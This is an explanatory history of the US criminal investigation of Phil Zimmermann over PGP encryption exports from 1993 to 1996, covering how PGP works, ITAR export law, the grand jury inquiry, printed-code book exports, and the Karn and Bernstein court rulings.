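# The US criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann over PGP encryption exports, 1993–1996

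## What PGP did and why US law treated it as a munition

Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, is a program for encrypting and signing e-mail and files. Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, released it free of charge in June 1991. He included the source code, the text that programmers read and write and that a compiler turns into a runnable program. Within a few years people all over the world were using PGP. US law at the time put encryption software on the same list as tanks and body armour, and exporting anything on that list required State Department permission. From 1993 to January 1996 a federal grand jury in San Jose, California, investigated whether PGP's spread abroad was a crime. Prosecutors charged nobody and never said why they closed the case.

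People who argue over whether states can control AI models now cite the Zimmermann case as a precedent. In the popular version, he printed his code as a book and the government gave up. Whether the case is a precedent depends largely on what PGP did and what the law then prohibited.

### How PGP protected a message

Older ciphers use the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. The two correspondents must first share that key over a channel nobody can tap, and if they have such a channel, they have little need for the cipher. Governments paid couriers to deliver their keys, an option ordinary people didn't have. *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, his statement for a later court case, describes couriers carrying keys to embassies in satchels handcuffed to their wrists.

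Public-key cryptography, which researchers developed in the late 1970s, removed the need for a courier to deliver secret keys. Each user publishes one key and keeps a second one secret. A message encrypted with either key can be decrypted only with the other.

*PGP User's Guide, Volume I* (Zimmermann, 1994) describes how Bob can use PGP to write to Alice, whom he has never met, once he has found her public key. If Bob wants to sign the message, PGP first reduces it to a 128-bit number called a digest and encrypts the digest with his secret key to make the signature. PGP then compresses the text and encrypts it with a fast conventional cipher called IDEA, using a random session key made for that message alone. It encrypts the session key with Alice's public key, using a method called RSA after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, and puts the encrypted key in the same file as the encrypted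 text. PGP doesn't use RSA on the text itself because RSA is far too slow for long texts. Alice's copy of PGP uses her secret key to recover the session key, then uses the session key to recover the text. If Bob signed the message, it also checks the signature with his public key.

In RSA, Alice picks two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a number e. To encrypt a number m, Bob computes c, the remainder when mᵉ is divided by n. Alice keeps secret a number d, chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). She recovers m as the remainder when cᵈ is divided by n. For example, if p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33, and if Alice chooses e = 3, d can be 7. Bob encrypts 4 as 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33, and Alice recovers 4 as the remainder when 31⁷ is divided by 33. Anyone who can factor n into its primes can work out d. That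 is easy for 33, but in the early 1990s nobody had publicly shown a way to recover two primes of a hundred digits each from their product.

So two strangers with home computers could now exchange messages that, as far as anyone outside the intelligence agencies knew, no government could read.

This description applies to PGP 2.0, released in September 1992, and later versions. The version Zimmermann released in June 1991 was weaker. It used RSA for the keys but encrypted the text with Bass-O-Matic, a cipher of his own that was not secure, according to the technology writer Simson Garfinkel in *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*. An international group of volunteers was able to replace Bass-O-Matic with IDEA because they had the source code.

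### Why Zimmermann gave it away

Zimmermann had been working toward such a program for years. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, dates his code for the very-large-number arithmetic that RSA needs to late 1986. He was also a peace activist, and Brookings' *How Joe Biden accidentally helped us all e-mail in private* reports that he thought dissidents could use a tool for secure communication. A sentence in a crime bill then made him rush to finish the project.

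Section 2201 of Senate Bill 266, the Comprehensive Counter-Terrorism Act of 1991, covered cooperation between telecommunications companies and the police. Its text, which the civil-liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation preserves in *Senate Bill 266* (1991), declared it "the sense of Congress" that makers and operators of communications systems should ensure that the government could "obtain the plain text contents of voice, data, and other communications" when the law authorised it. Garfinkel reports that Senator Joseph Biden had insisted on the sentence. A sense-of-Congress clause states an opinion and binds nobody. According to the explanation in the Congressional Record, the section encouraged companies to build equipment the government could access and gave the police no new surveillance powers. Garfinkel writes that many readers nonetheless took it for a ban on any encryption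 the FBI could not break.

Zimmermann knew that the clause was non-binding, but he feared it might be followed by a binding law forcing manufacturers to put "trap doors" in their products. He worked on PGP through the first half of 1991 and, as Zimmermann (2001) recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, missed five mortgage payments. On 5 June he gave the program to friends, who put it online. Two days later the Electronic Frontier Foundation announced, in EFFector's *Senate Anti-Encryption Bill Withdrawn* (1991), that the replacement crime bill no longer contained the encryption clause that had made him hurry.

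Zimmermann's fear had some basis. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones and similar equipment, and planned for the government to keep a copy of each chip's key. The White House pressed industry to adopt the chip but didn't require it, so the policy moved in the direction Zimmermann had predicted but didn't go as far.

Zimmermann charged nothing for PGP because he wanted as many copies as possible in circulation before anyone could outlaw it. In his court declaration he said that he wanted the American public to have cryptography "before it became illegal to use it", and that giving it away would "inoculate the body politic". Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, wrote that he had also wanted PGP to spread worldwide, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments, but could not say so during the investigation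 because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. The two accounts are compatible, but he had a strong legal reason to talk only about Americans during the investigation, so his public statements from 1993 to 1996 are weak evidence of how far he hoped the program would spread.

### What the government was protecting

Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but the government controlled its export. The official reason was to protect foreign intelligence gathering. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and reads foreign communications, which is harder when foreigners use good encryption.

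The fullest public statement of this reason came in a lawsuit by Philip Karn, an engineer who sued the State Department when it refused to release a disk of encryption source code he wanted to export from arms controls. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told the court that the wider such products spread, the more easily the agency's foreign targets could keep the US government from learning things "vital to national security interests". Judge Charles Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, accepted this as the government's real motive. Karn did not dispute the motive, but argued that the restriction achieved nothing because foreigners could already get the same algorithms from the internet and other sources. Richey declined to weigh that argument because he thought the judgment belonged to the President.

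Garfinkel reports that even before PGP, federal officials had told RSA Data Security, the company that licensed the RSA patent, that its technology threatened national security, and the government had barred it from selling its best products abroad. Unlike a commercial product, PGP came with free source code. Robert Morris Sr., by then retired from the NSA, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had worried the code would teach many people how to write strong public-key software. This is a second-hand recollection, but it fits what happened, since outside programmers did take the code and improve it.

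In his 1995 preface, Zimmermann argued that the government also used export restrictions to discourage any encryption within the United States that it did not control. Crowell's statement does not support this claim, but the restrictions gave companies that wanted to sell the same product at home and abroad a clear incentive to build the weaker version.

### The Munitions List and the licence requirement

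Under the Arms Export Control Act (22 U.S.C. § 2778), the President decides which goods and services count as "defense articles" and "defense services" and regulates their export. Presidents had delegated this job to the Secretary of State, whose department wrote the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The regulations include the Munitions List, which sets out the controlled items by category.

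The US Munitions List placed encryption in Category XIII, "Auxiliary Military Equipment". Paragraph (b)(1) covered cryptographic systems, equipment and components, as well as "software with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". Software was covered based on what it could do, and the entry set no minimum strength. Under the revised ITAR in the Federal Register (1993), it did not matter whether someone abroad would use an article for military or civilian ends, so a program was not exempt because it was for private e-mail. The entry kept this scope until the end of 1996, when a rule in the Federal Register (1996) narrowed it to military encryption and civilian products passed to the Commerce Department.

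Anyone who wanted to export a listed article had to register with the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls and get a licence first. "Export" included sending an article out of the country "in any manner", but it was unclear whether that covered posting a file on a computer network in the United States. A wilful violation of the Act carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Because the violation had to be wilful, a prosecutor had to prove the person's state of mind as well as the act.

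An export licence was hard to get for a program like PGP, but easier for products with weaker encryption. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry on a review of seven or fifteen days that moved mass-market programs with 40-bit keys to the Commerce Department's lighter rules. IDEA, the cipher PGP used, has a 128-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

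An exporter unsure whether a product was on the list could ask for a formal ruling by filing a commodity jurisdiction request. The applicant described the product and its history and sent seven sets of supporting documents. The State Department consulted the Defense and Commerce Departments and then ruled. A product on the list needed a State Department licence; other products usually fell under Commerce. Under the rules, applicants were to receive a preliminary answer within ten working days and could ask for faster handling if they had no decision after 45 days. They could appeal twice, both times within the State Department. Karn used both appeals, and the process for his disk took fifteen months, from March 1994 to a final refusal in June 1995. In its first ruling on the disk, the department listed IDEA, PGP's main cipher, among the algorithms whose source code the disk contained, so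 it plainly thought it controlled that kind of software.

### The public domain exemption

ITAR exempted information in the "public domain", which it defined as published information generally available to the public, for example through bookstores, subscriptions, public libraries or open conferences. PGP and its source code were free to anyone who wanted them, so PGP seemed at first to qualify for the exemption.

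The government answered that the exemption applied only to "technical data", such as blueprints and instructions, and that encryption software did not qualify. The U.S. Department of State (1994) explained its reasoning in an October letter rejecting Karn's first appeal. The definition of technical data included some software related to defense articles. But under section 121.8(f), which defined software and gave Category XIII(b) as an example, exporters were to apply for a technical data licence only if the Munitions List did not specifically name their software. By this reasoning, encryption software was a defense article in its own right, so publishing it did not exempt it from control.

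The text of the regulation leaves room for doubt about this. The department relied on an instruction about which licence to apply for. That instruction doesn't explicitly exclude software named on the list from technical data, and the same paragraph counts "algorithms" and "application programs" as software. Karn argued that his disk was in the public domain. Richey found the government's reading reasonable, but only in March 1996, two months after the Zimmermann investigation had ended.

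The wording quoted here took effect on 22 July 1993, two years after PGP's release. Encryption software was already controlled in 1991, but an argument about the exact words of the exemption would have had to start from the older text. The State Department had last substantially revised the regulations in 1984. The changes it listed in 1993 included a definition of technical data that now covered certain software and a longer list of ways for technical data to enter the public domain. Even that longer list does not mention computer networks. The closest entry is public release "in any form", which required prior approval from the responsible government agency.

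### No review by the courts

Courts can normally overrule an agency that misapplies its own rules. But in 1989 Congress added section 2778(h) to the Act, under which the designation of items as defense articles "shall not be subject to judicial review".

Karn read this narrowly. He argued that judges could not question the decision to put "cryptographic software" on the list but could still decide whether a given disk counted as cryptographic software. Richey called that reading "strained and unreasonable". He reasoned that if every exporter who lost a commodity jurisdiction ruling could sue, the courts would face endless suits and would be second-guessing the President on foreign policy. Courts could still hear constitutional claims, as both sides agreed, so an exporter could argue that the controls violated the First Amendment's protection of speech.

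It is less certain how much this would have hurt a defendant in a criminal trial. The nearest precedent came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind judges in San Jose. In 1988 it ruled that a man convicted of exporting laser mirrors without a licence could not challenge the Commerce Department's finding that his mirrors were on its control list. That case arose under a different statute, although Richey treated the two statutes as parts of a single scheme. Under the same approach, a defendant in San Jose would have had little room to argue that PGP did not belong on the Munitions List. He could still have disputed that an export took place, that he made it, or that he meant to break the law.

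## The grand jury investigation, 1993–1996

On 12 February 1993 a criminal investigator from the US Customs Service in San Jose telephoned Zimmermann in Boulder and said she wanted to fly out the following week to ask him how PGP had left the country. Zimmermann (1993) wrote down his answer the same day in *PGP Customs investigation*. He said he hadn't exported it, but that software published on American internet sites can leak overseas. The investigator told him he had no legal duty to answer her questions. She already had a copy of the user's guide to PGP 2.0.

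Harrington (1996) reported in *Cyber Rebel* that Zimmermann first thought the Customs agents wanted his help. When he realised they were investigating him, he hired Philip Dubois, a criminal defence lawyer in Boulder. Two agents met Zimmermann and Dubois later that month. Dubois rarely let clients talk to investigators, but he made an exception because he thought Zimmermann was clearly not a criminal.

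### Who posted PGP

Jim Warren, a California computer columnist, gave the fullest account of the 1991 release in Computer underground Digest (1995). Warren wrote that Zimmermann gave a copy of PGP to Kelly Goen, an acquaintance in the San Francisco Bay Area, and agreed that Goen should distribute it. Around the start of June 1991, Goen drove through the Bay Area with a laptop and a device for connecting it to a telephone handset. He uploaded copies from a pay phone for a few minutes, then drove miles to another one. He told Warren he wanted copies scattered across the country before the government could get an injunction. According to Warren, Goen uploaded only to computers in the United States, and Zimmermann uploaded nothing.

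Warren pieced this together four years later from notes and memory, while campaigning for Zimmermann. His account is useful to both sides. Uploading only to American computers suggests that the two men did not mean to export anything. But they also expected the government to object and hurried to act first, although they feared a ban on encryption at home.

### The subpoenas

By September 1993 the case was before a federal grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears a prosecutor's evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. William Keane, an assistant US attorney in San Jose, ran the investigation. He subpoenaed two companies. ViaCrypt, in Phoenix, planned to start selling a licensed version of PGP in November. Austin Code Works, in Texas, sold Moby Crypto, a collection of encryption source code that included PGP.

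ViaCrypt had to produce all its correspondence, contracts, payments and records on international distribution involving the company, PGP, Zimmermann or anyone acting for him. Zimmermann (1993) quoted the order in *PGP Customs investigation subpoena*. Austin Code Works had to produce the same kinds of records for Moby Crypto and "any other commercial product related to PGP and RSA Source Code". Ward (1993), who compiled Moby Crypto, published the text of that order in *Subpoena served on Crypto*. Both orders covered the period from 1 June 1991, so Keane was evidently interested in PGP's first release.

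Sources disagree about when the companies received the subpoenas. *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs* (Markoff, 1993), in the New York Times, reported that both received them on 9 September. Zimmermann gave 14 September for ViaCrypt, and Ward gave 10:30 p.m. on 16 September for Austin Code Works. Westword's *A Cure for the Common Code* (1993) gives the same two dates. The subpoenas are dated 9 September, which Markoff probably mistook for the delivery date.

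Leonard Mikus, ViaCrypt's president, told Markoff that prosecutors were on a "fishing expedition". Neither ViaCrypt nor Austin Code Works had written PGP or had been selling it in 1991, and both said they sold only within the export rules. *Cryptography Fires Up the Feds* (Erickson, 1993) noted that Austin Code Works advertised Moby Crypto as "not for export". An NSA employee had nevertheless phoned the company about the product before the subpoena arrived, and the State Department had written to the company about offering cryptographic source code for export. Austin Code Works took Moby Crypto and a second encryption product off sale.

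That month Keane's office told Zimmermann that he was a target of the investigation, meaning someone prosecutors might well charge.

### What set off the inquiry

Customs told Zimmermann that the case had gone to a grand jury because the State Department had recently ruled that PGP was not exportable. That ruling may explain the subpoenas, but not why an investigator had called him in February.

One common explanation for the investigation is that RSA Data Security complained to the government. The company did have a grievance, because it believed that Zimmermann had used its patented method without permission. Its president, James Bidzos, said in *Cipher Probe* (Bulkeley, 1994) that people at the company joked that PGP stood for "Pretty Good Piracy". He told Westword that Zimmermann had signed a promise to stop distributing PGP and had broken it ever since. Zimmermann replied that he had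 kept the promise in the strictest legal sense, because volunteers had distributed the program on his advice.

RSA's grievance against Zimmermann isn't evidence that it complained to Customs. Erickson suggested that competitors might have pressured the government, but added that nobody knew. Customs and Keane declined to discuss the case with reporters. Some later biographies of Zimmermann state as fact that RSA reported him, but the public documents from the investigation don't confirm it.

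Police also had complaints about PGP. In Sacramento County, detectives investigating a man for child abuse found a computer diary that he had encrypted with PGP. They thought it might name other teenage victims, but neither their own experts nor the Los Angeles police could read it. The man went to prison for 68 months for trafficking in child pornography and trying to have a witness killed, but detectives could not catch any of his suspected associates. Brian Kennedy, who led the investigation, told Westword that Zimmermann had "protected people who are preying on children" and that he took no responsibility for what his program did. Jim Kallstrom, an FBI official who worked on computer crime, asked whether Americans wanted a network on which major criminals could operate beyond the reach of the law.

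Zimmermann told Harrington that he had lost sleep over such uses but believed that privacy did more good than harm, including for rebels in Burma who relied on PGP. The detectives' complaint describes a real harm, but the export rules could not have prevented it, because the man in the Sacramento case lived in California, where anyone could legally use PGP. Kennedy's objection supports restricting strong encryption within the United States, which Congress had not done.

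### Dulles airport, November 1994

On 9 November 1994 Zimmermann landed at Dulles airport, near Washington, after a speaking trip to Europe. Customs officers diverted him from the normal line and searched his luggage. Special Agent Michael Winters then questioned him at length about his itinerary, his speeches, earlier trips abroad and whether he had exported PGP. Winters mentioned the criminal investigation. Zimmermann later declared under penalty of perjury that he had asked repeatedly for a lawyer and had not been allowed one. Winters told him to expect the same treatment every time he came home until the investigation ended.

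Kenneth Bass, one of Zimmermann's lawyers, protested to Customs two weeks later in a letter published as *Zimmermann interrogated without counsel* (Bass, 1994). He accepted that officers could inspect a returning traveller's belongings for import duty, but objected that they had used the border to question the target of a criminal case without his lawyer present. These accounts all come from Zimmermann's side, and Customs' version is not public.

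In Wired, Garfinkel wrote that Zimmermann had gone to Europe "to tell the world how to use PGP". Dubois wrote to the magazine denying this and saying that his client had spoken only about public policy. The distinction mattered because ITAR also counted disclosing technical data to a foreigner as an export, as Stay (1997) explains in *Cryptic Controversy*, a law review note on the case. A talk on how PGP worked might have given Keane something new to investigate.

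Zimmermann's lawyers arranged to meet Keane for the first time on 12 January 1995. Charlie Merritt, the cryptographer who had taught Zimmermann the arithmetic behind RSA, testified before the grand jury. Warren also received a subpoena, but in March he spent four hours with Keane instead of testifying. Warren found him reasonable and thought Keane would probably prosecute.

### What prosecutors would have had to prove

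Miller, in *Phil Zimmermann Legal Defense Fund Appeal*, expected any charge to be brought under the Arms Export Control Act, for exporting PGP without a licence. Keane would have needed to prove that PGP was on the Munitions List, that someone had exported it, that Zimmermann was responsible and that he had acted wilfully. The first was the easiest to prove because, according to Customs, the State Department had already ruled that PGP was not exportable. A defendant would probably have had little room to dispute that ruling, although Stay notes that the list exempted some low-grade encryption devices, and the cipher in the June 1991 version was insecure.

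Proving an export was harder. Dubois argued in *Dubois' correspondence* that no law settled whether posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. In his view, whoever moved a copy of PGP abroad was the exporter. The government could answer that putting a file on a network open to the whole world was a way of sending it abroad. Even Danny Weitzner of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an opponent of the controls, said in Reason's *Code Blues* that "mere posting" was "tantamount to exporting".

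The answer might have depended on where the uploader put the files. Keane told Warren that he was pursuing the case in California because PGP had spread mainly through Usenet, from a Bay Area online service called the WELL. Usenet was a worldwide system of discussion groups whose computers automatically passed postings to one another. Unless the sender restricted it, a posting could reach foreign computers without anyone abroad requesting it. A file on an American bulletin board, by contrast, stayed there until someone downloaded it. Warren described uploads to bulletin boards and other American computers, and thought Keane understood the networks poorly. If Keane was right about Usenet, his case was stronger than Zimmermann's supporters acknowledged.

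The government had also tolerated similar conduct. Warren pointed out that many American internet computers held other encryption software subject to the same export controls, and that MIT was openly distributing PGP from one of its own computers. MIT made people answer four questions before downloading, but Dubois noted that its copies also leaked abroad. Failing to prosecute others doesn't make an act legal, but it would have made it harder to persuade a jury that everyone understood posting software online to be exporting it.

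It helped Zimmermann that he had not uploaded PGP himself, but Dubois acknowledged that the government could also try to prove a conspiracy. That requires an agreement to commit the crime and at least one act to carry it out. Warren's account describes both, but the agreement was to post PGP on American computers. That would be a conspiracy to export only if posting was itself exporting or if the two men intended the program to go abroad. The Ethical Spectacle (1995) reported that the defence expected prosecutors to argue that it was foreseeable PGP would leave the country. The problem with this argument is that almost anything an author publishes in the United States can foreseeably end up abroad.

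Dubois also said that "measures were taken" to keep PGP in the country. In his letters he gave no details and conceded that the measures had failed. They would still have been evidence that nobody intended an export. They could also have helped prosecutors prove wilfulness, because someone who takes precautions against exporting a program probably knows that exporting it is illegal. Most federal appeals courts now hold that a defendant must have known his conduct was unlawful but need not have known which rule he was breaking, according to ArentFox Schiff's *ITAR Criminal Violations*. Prosecutors most needed evidence that Zimmermann wanted PGP to spread abroad, which he did not say publicly until 2021.

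The constitutional arguments were also uncertain. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had sent aircraft manuals to South Africa, even though the information was publicly available in the United States. Stay thinks Zimmermann could have distinguished that case because ITAR, unlike the law on South Africa, exempted material in the public domain. But the State Department denied that this exemption covered encryption software, so the defence would have had to win that dispute first.

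Stay cites stronger support for the defence from the Justice Department. In 1983 it told Congress that using ITAR against people who spread technical data without being involved in any potentially dangerous foreign conduct would "raise serious constitutional problems". To prosecute Zimmermann, Keane would have been asking a court to apply ITAR to a man whose defence was that he had published software for Americans.

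### The closing letter

On 11 January 1996 Keane told Dubois in a two-sentence faxed letter that Zimmermann would not be prosecuted over "the posting to USENET in June 1991" of PGP and that the investigation was closed. Dubois (1996) reproduced the letter in *News Release*, along with a press statement from Keane's superior, US Attorney Michael Yamaguchi. Yamaguchi said that his office had declined to prosecute "any individuals" and would not comment on the reasons.

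The plural referred to a second person whom prosecutors had also investigated. Joe Burton, a San Francisco lawyer, had represented that person pro bono. Dubois still declined to name Burton's client, citing privacy. Warren had written in 1995 that the investigation concerned Zimmermann and Goen, but the defence never confirmed the second name. Zimmermann thanked Burton as counsel for "the co-defendant", although nobody was ever charged. No court ruled on whether posting software is exporting it, so the case set no legal precedent.

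Keane stressed that the law had not changed. According to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, he told reporters that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first". Dubois similarly warned Zimmermann's supporters that exporting encryption software was still illegal and that people who did it would probably be prosecuted.

Dubois offered several guesses about why the government had stopped. Zimmermann might not have broken the law. The government might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Or it might have wanted to avoid a public argument about whether citizens have a right to communicate in complete privacy.

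It is plausible that prosecutors feared a bad ruling, because the legal uncertainty was useful to the government. As long as no court had decided the question, Keane could tell programmers to consult the State Department before posting anything. If the government had lost at trial, programmers could have ignored that advice much more easily. But prosecutors might also have concluded that they couldn't prove who had moved PGP abroad or what Zimmermann had intended, and no public evidence rules that out.

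IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported that Keane had consulted the Justice Department and other administration officials before deciding. This makes a policy motive possible but is weak evidence for one, because Keane had already told Warren that he kept his superiors in Washington informed, and Warren had heard that an indictment needed their approval. Keane and Yamaguchi both cautioned against reading a policy change into the decision. Neither mentioned in his written statement the book of PGP source code that MIT Press had published in 1995.

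### What it cost Zimmermann

For almost three years Zimmermann, who had two children, did not know whether he would go to prison. Dubois thought he could face up to 51 months. Zimmermann told Harrington that he had been wearing a suit and watching what he said because of the investigation. His missed mortgage payments dated from 1991, before the investigation began. Some accounts blame the investigation for them, and Dubois corrected a newspaper that did so.

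His lawyers donated most of their time. Dubois estimated that their full fees would have been between the low and middle six figures in dollars. Supporters gave from $1 to an anonymous $10,000, and the defence fund reached the middle five figures. The publicity also made Zimmermann famous. Within weeks of the closing letter, venture capitalists were flying to Boulder to offer him money for his next product, a program for encrypting telephone calls.

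## Source code exported as printed books, and what the courts said

The State Department was already treating printed encryption code differently from electronic code before MIT Press published PGP as a book. On 12 February 1994 Philip Karn, who would later sue the department, asked it to rule on *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several encryption algorithms in Part Five. On 2 March the department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control, but that this answer did not cover two disks of code that readers could get from Schneier. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the code from Part Five. On 11 May the department ruled that the disk was a munition and needed an export licence.

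### The difference between a page and a disk

The government gave its reasons in November 1995, after Karn sued. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Defendants' Statement of Material Facts*, the code on the disk could make a computer encrypt, as well as be read on a screen. To make it run, a programmer had to add input and output routines, compile the code and type a command. Someone starting from the book first had to scan the pages and correct the scanner's mistakes. The early editions also had a misprint in one cipher, FEAL-8, that was corrected on Karn's disk, so even a perfect scan of that listing would have produced a program that didn't work.

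Karn's lawyers, including Zimmermann's lawyer Kenneth Bass, replied that the disk could not encrypt anything by itself either. Bass and Cooper (1995), in *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, pointed out that its files matched the printed listings, including the comments, which a compiler ignores and only a human reader can use. They estimated that an average programmer could make a working program in under two hours from the disk and under five from the book. Their figures for typing and proofreading suggest a somewhat larger gap, but still less than a day's work.

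The government was right that the disk saved the work of typing in printed code. But its main worry was foreign intelligence targets, and a foreign army could easily spare someone for a day to type in a cipher. The difference between disk and book mattered more in practice for a long program like PGP.

The government also argued that it could have restricted the book, so it did not accept that anyone had a right to export code on paper. Its lawyers wrote that if readers could turn printed code into software, that might "compel reconsideration of the status of printed source codes".

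### The MIT Press book

Zimmermann knew about the ruling on Schneier's book when he decided to print PGP. In his preface, dated November 1994, he wrote that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library, and that readers could scan the code back into a computer.

Robert Prior, Zimmermann's editor at MIT Press, said in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Robert V. Prior*, that he sent page proofs to the State Department on 24 January 1995 with a letter arguing that the book was not on the Munitions List. According to Zimmermann, the request stated that the book contained all the code needed for a full version of PGP 2.6.2, printed in a font that scanners could read.

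A month later Prior learned that the request was numbered CJ 052-95 and that the review should take 20 to 30 days. He telephoned every week or two, and on 26 April he asked in writing for faster handling. On 6 June, still without an answer, MIT Press shipped the book to its British warehouse and to customers in Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan. That day a State Department official told Prior that the Commerce Department considered the book generally available to the public and thought Commerce should have jurisdiction over it. The official added informally that the NSA had recommended controlling the book under ITAR, but said he could not confirm this in writing. MIT Press sold out two printings, and the government neither answered the request nor tried to stop the sales.

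In his declaration, Zimmermann says the book came out in March 1995. Prior's date is more reliable because he managed the publication and was still pressing for an answer in late April, before a planned May release.

Little evidence supports the popular claim that this book ended the investigation, beyond the fact that Keane closed the case seven months after the book shipped. Keane was investigating a posting from June 1991, and a book published four years later could not change whether that posting was an export. The government also had not conceded that the book was legal. Two months before Keane closed the case, government lawyers told Judge Richey that they might have to reconsider the status of printed code. None of the explanations Dubois offered involved the book. Prosecutors may have worried about how a jury would react to a trial over a program that foreigners could buy in a bookshop,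 but no public document shows that they did.

The book also did little to spread PGP. Version 2.6.2 had already leaked abroad electronically from MIT's free distribution. According to the *pgp-faq*, a user guide, programmers built the international version, 2.6.3i, from MIT's illegally exported source code, so they did not need to scan the book.

### The rule of December 1996

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules for civilian items with possible military use. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the order into effect on 30 December. The rule still required a licence to export most strong encryption anywhere except Canada. For two years, companies could export products with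 56-bit keys more easily if they promised to develop "recoverable" products, which would let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge.

The rule kept the distinction between Karn's book and his disk by exempting printed source code but covering the same code on a disk or CD-ROM, even if anyone could get it for free. The government said it was still reviewing whether to control printed code that a scanner could read, and reserved the right to control it.

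The rule also settled for future cases the main legal question in the Zimmermann case. Posting encryption code on an internet site or bulletin board that foreigners could reach now counted as exporting it, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions. The approved method was to check that each requesting computer was in the United States, warn the user about the export rules and have the user acknowledge them. MIT was already doing much the same for PGP. The Bureau of Export Administration said the rule restricted nothing new, which would mean that posting had always been exporting. But the bureau had to write a special definition of "export" for encryption software, which supports Dubois's argument that the earlier law was unclear.

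Clinton also determined that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and exempted encryption from the usual provisions on foreign availability. Karn (1997), in *Prepared Statement of Philip R. Karn, Jr*, told Congress that the new rules gave no real relief. The government no longer called his disk a munition, he said, but "I could still go to jail for exporting one".

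### How volunteers scanned PGP 5.0

The best-known book export took place in 1997, more than a year after the Zimmermann investigation ended. That June, PGP Inc., Zimmermann's new company, published about 6,000 pages of PGP 5.0 source code in 12 volumes. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian privacy activist, and several others had bought a set and brought it to Norway for scanning. A copy of the finished program had already appeared on a Dutch server, presumably through an illegal export. Scanning was slower, but it gave Europeans a legally exported version.

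PGP Inc. designed the books to be scanned. It used OCR-B, a typeface that scanners read easily, and printed a checksum on each line, which is a short code calculated from the line's characters. After scanning, a computer recalculates the code, and a mismatch means the scanner has misread something. Blank space caused the most trouble. In *Comments on PGP5.0 OCR* (1997), Mark Grant complained that the checksum also counted spaces and tabs. The books marked tabs with a special character, but most lines also had invisible spaces next to the tabs, so a line could fail the check even after a proofreader had got every visible character right.

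The same discussion shows how hard it was to distinguish print from software. Adam Back, a British programmer, suggested saving paper by printing the code as two-dimensional barcodes, which would still be printed matter but which no human could read. Another participant proposed sending the scanned text back to the United States, comparing it with the original there and exporting only a list of corrections, which would contain no encryption code.

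Scanning and correcting PGP 5.5 took much less time than PGP 5.0, for which Schumacher had recruited proofreaders around the world. He and Teun Nijssen, of Tilburg University in the Netherlands, did all 5,000 pages by themselves in about 100 hours between Christmas and 5 January. *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998) relays a message in which Nijssen explained how. Their scanner fed itself 50 pages at a time and took just under 30 seconds a page. The new books had visible marks for tabs and a tiny black triangle for every extra space. A new repair program corrected typical scanning errors, so 100 pages took between half an hour and four hours to fix.

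PGP Inc. may have helped export the books as well as publish them. Schumacher said that the company had no part in the scanning of 5.0. But Hoffman (2020), in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, recalls that as a senior employee he secretly packed a set of the books and gave it to an activist, who sent it abroad by FedEx. Both accounts could be true if Schumacher's group used other copies. Hoffman also writes that export officials questioned the company's lawyer and told him two weeks later that selling a book was legal. He says the government took encryption off the Munitions List a few months after that, but it had done so about six months before PGP Inc. published the books, so their export could not have been the cause.

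### What the courts decided

Karn got the first ruling in March 1996, when Richey upheld the export control on his disk. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code, and applied the Supreme Court's test from *United States v. O'Brien*. Under that test, the government may incidentally restrict speech if it has the constitutional power to act, serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and restricts no more speech than it needs to. Richey found that the government controlled the disk because of what the disk helped computers do. He thought it rational to treat the book differently, since Karn admitted that the book took more time and effort to use. He did not decide whether the government could also control the book.

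Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had been a doctoral student at Berkeley, had more success with a different argument. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled less than four printed pages, and wanted to publish the code, a paper about it and instructions in English. The State Department first told him he needed a licence for all three, and dropped its claim to the paper only after he sued in February 1995. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel, of the federal district court in San Francisco, held that source code is speech. In December she ruled that ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. By then Clinton had ordered the transfer of encryption licensing to the Commerce Department. Patel struck down the department's new rules too, in August 1997,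 but suspended her order while the government appealed.

On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision 2–1. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, so their discretion was almost unlimited. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who faced no deadline. Applicants could not appeal to a court.

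Richey considered why the government controlled encryption and was satisfied that it did not want to suppress ideas. Fletcher thought the motive did not matter, because officials with unlimited power over publication can abuse it whatever the rule's purpose. Judge Thomas Nelson, in dissent, thought most people wanted encryption code to protect their messages, not for the ideas in it. He also argued that the exemption for print showed the government was targeting what the code did.

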